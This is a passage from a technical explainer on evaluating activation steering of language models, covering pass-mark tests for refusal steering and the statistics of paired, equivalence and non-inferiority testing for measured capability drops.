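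- **Utility.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness.** The probability of the desired answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value in the worst of six difficult conditions. These include a new role for the model, a Chinese translation, and questions encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

They applied all three tests to refusal with two steering methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and ITI, which finds its direction by training a classifier on the activations. Each refusal question had two possible answers. Half of the results show the pattern:

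| Model and method | Probability of desired answer | Change in utility (points) | Worst-case retention | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% | utility |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% | utility |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% | utility, robustness |

None of the eight combinations passed the control test. CAA passed the utility test on all four models and ITI on none.

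Pass marks prevent a good result in one area from making up for a bad one in another. On Llama-2-13B, ITI kept 97.6% of its effect on average over the six conditions, but only 65.3% with Base64. SteerScope's combined score also lets good results offset bad ones. A model that loses 55 points in mathematics and nothing else has a combined damage of 0.05, the same as a model that loses 5 points on every measure. A limit of 10 points per measure would reject the first model and accept the second.

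The protection works only where each ability has its own limit. FaithSteer-BENCH averages four benchmarks in its utility test, so CAA passed on Qwen even though the score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, fell by 4 points. A model can also pass a ratio-based test more easily if its starting value is low. Gemma-7B with CAA was the only combination to pass the robustness test, but with Base64 the probability of the desired answer was 0.48, about chance. CAA failed on Llama-2-7B, where that probability was slightly higher, at 0.51. Gemma passed because its probability under normal conditions was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 for Llama, so its relative drop was smaller.

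Results near a pass mark are also uncertain. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour. If so, the reported variance of 0.05 implies a standard error of about 0.03 for CAA's gain of 0.12 on Llama-2-7B, so the test can't establish whether the true gain reaches the required 0.15. Ding and colleagues also chose each strength only for how much control it gave. ITI failed the utility test at the strength chosen this way, but it might have passed at a weaker one.

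### Testing for a drop

Whether a developer uses curves or pass marks, she has to decide if a measured loss is real. Kübler and colleagues recommend a paired test, which compares the two models question by question. The result depends only on the answers that flip between right and wrong. If the edit did no harm overall, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. As shown earlier, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(V / N), where V is the share of the N answers that flip. If 10% of 1,000 answers flip, the standard error is √(0.10 / 1,000), or one percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 2.2 points if both accuracies are near 50%, because it ignores that the models get many of the same questions right or wrong.

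Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, the edited model gets 60 wrong that the original got right and 40 right that the original got wrong, so accuracy falls by 2 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of 60 or more losses among those 100 changed answers would be 2.8%, so this result is fairly good evidence of harm. A test that compared only the two models' overall accuracy would put the chance of such a drop at about 19%, and the developer might dismiss it.

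Suppose she had used only 100 questions and found six losses and four gains. The drop is again 2 points, but if losses and gains were equally likely, six or more of the ten changes would be losses 38% of the time. She could truthfully report "no significant drop", yet the standard error is 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4. A smaller test is more likely to find no significant drop, so that finding is weak evidence that the edit is safe.

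### Testing for equivalence

To show that an edit did little harm, the developer needs an equivalence test. She states in advance the largest change, m, that she would accept, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m. Singh uses a 90% interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the example with 1,000 questions, the interval is −2 ± 1.6 points, or −3.6 to −0.4. The edit fails if m is 3 points but passes if m is 4, even though the loss is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero.

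If only losses matter, the lower end of the interval is enough, and statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. For an edit that truly changes nothing overall, the number of questions needed to pass it 80% of the time is

N = V · (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

With 10% flips and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,550 questions. Singh also uses it for the two-sided test, where it underestimates the number needed. With 1,550 questions, a harmless edit would stay within both limits only 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 2,140 questions. Halving the margin quadruples either number.

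The number of questions a test needs depends more on the flip rate than on how hard the questions are. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, the typical flip rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. By his formula, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA.

The more tests an edit must pass, the more likely a harmless edit is to fail at least one. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. The developer can use more questions per test or accept wider margins for less important abilities, but she must decide before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call tools, shows why the timing matters. It reports that five differences all fell within 7 points of zero, but the researchers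 added that margin after seeing the outcomes, at a reviewer's suggestion, and they describe the result as exploratory. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something with practical meaning, such as a service requirement or the known noise between runs, rather than on a round number.

Few developers follow this advice. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Even a well-run equivalence test on accuracy measures only capability. Of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, 145 found exactly the same accuracy for both models, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.
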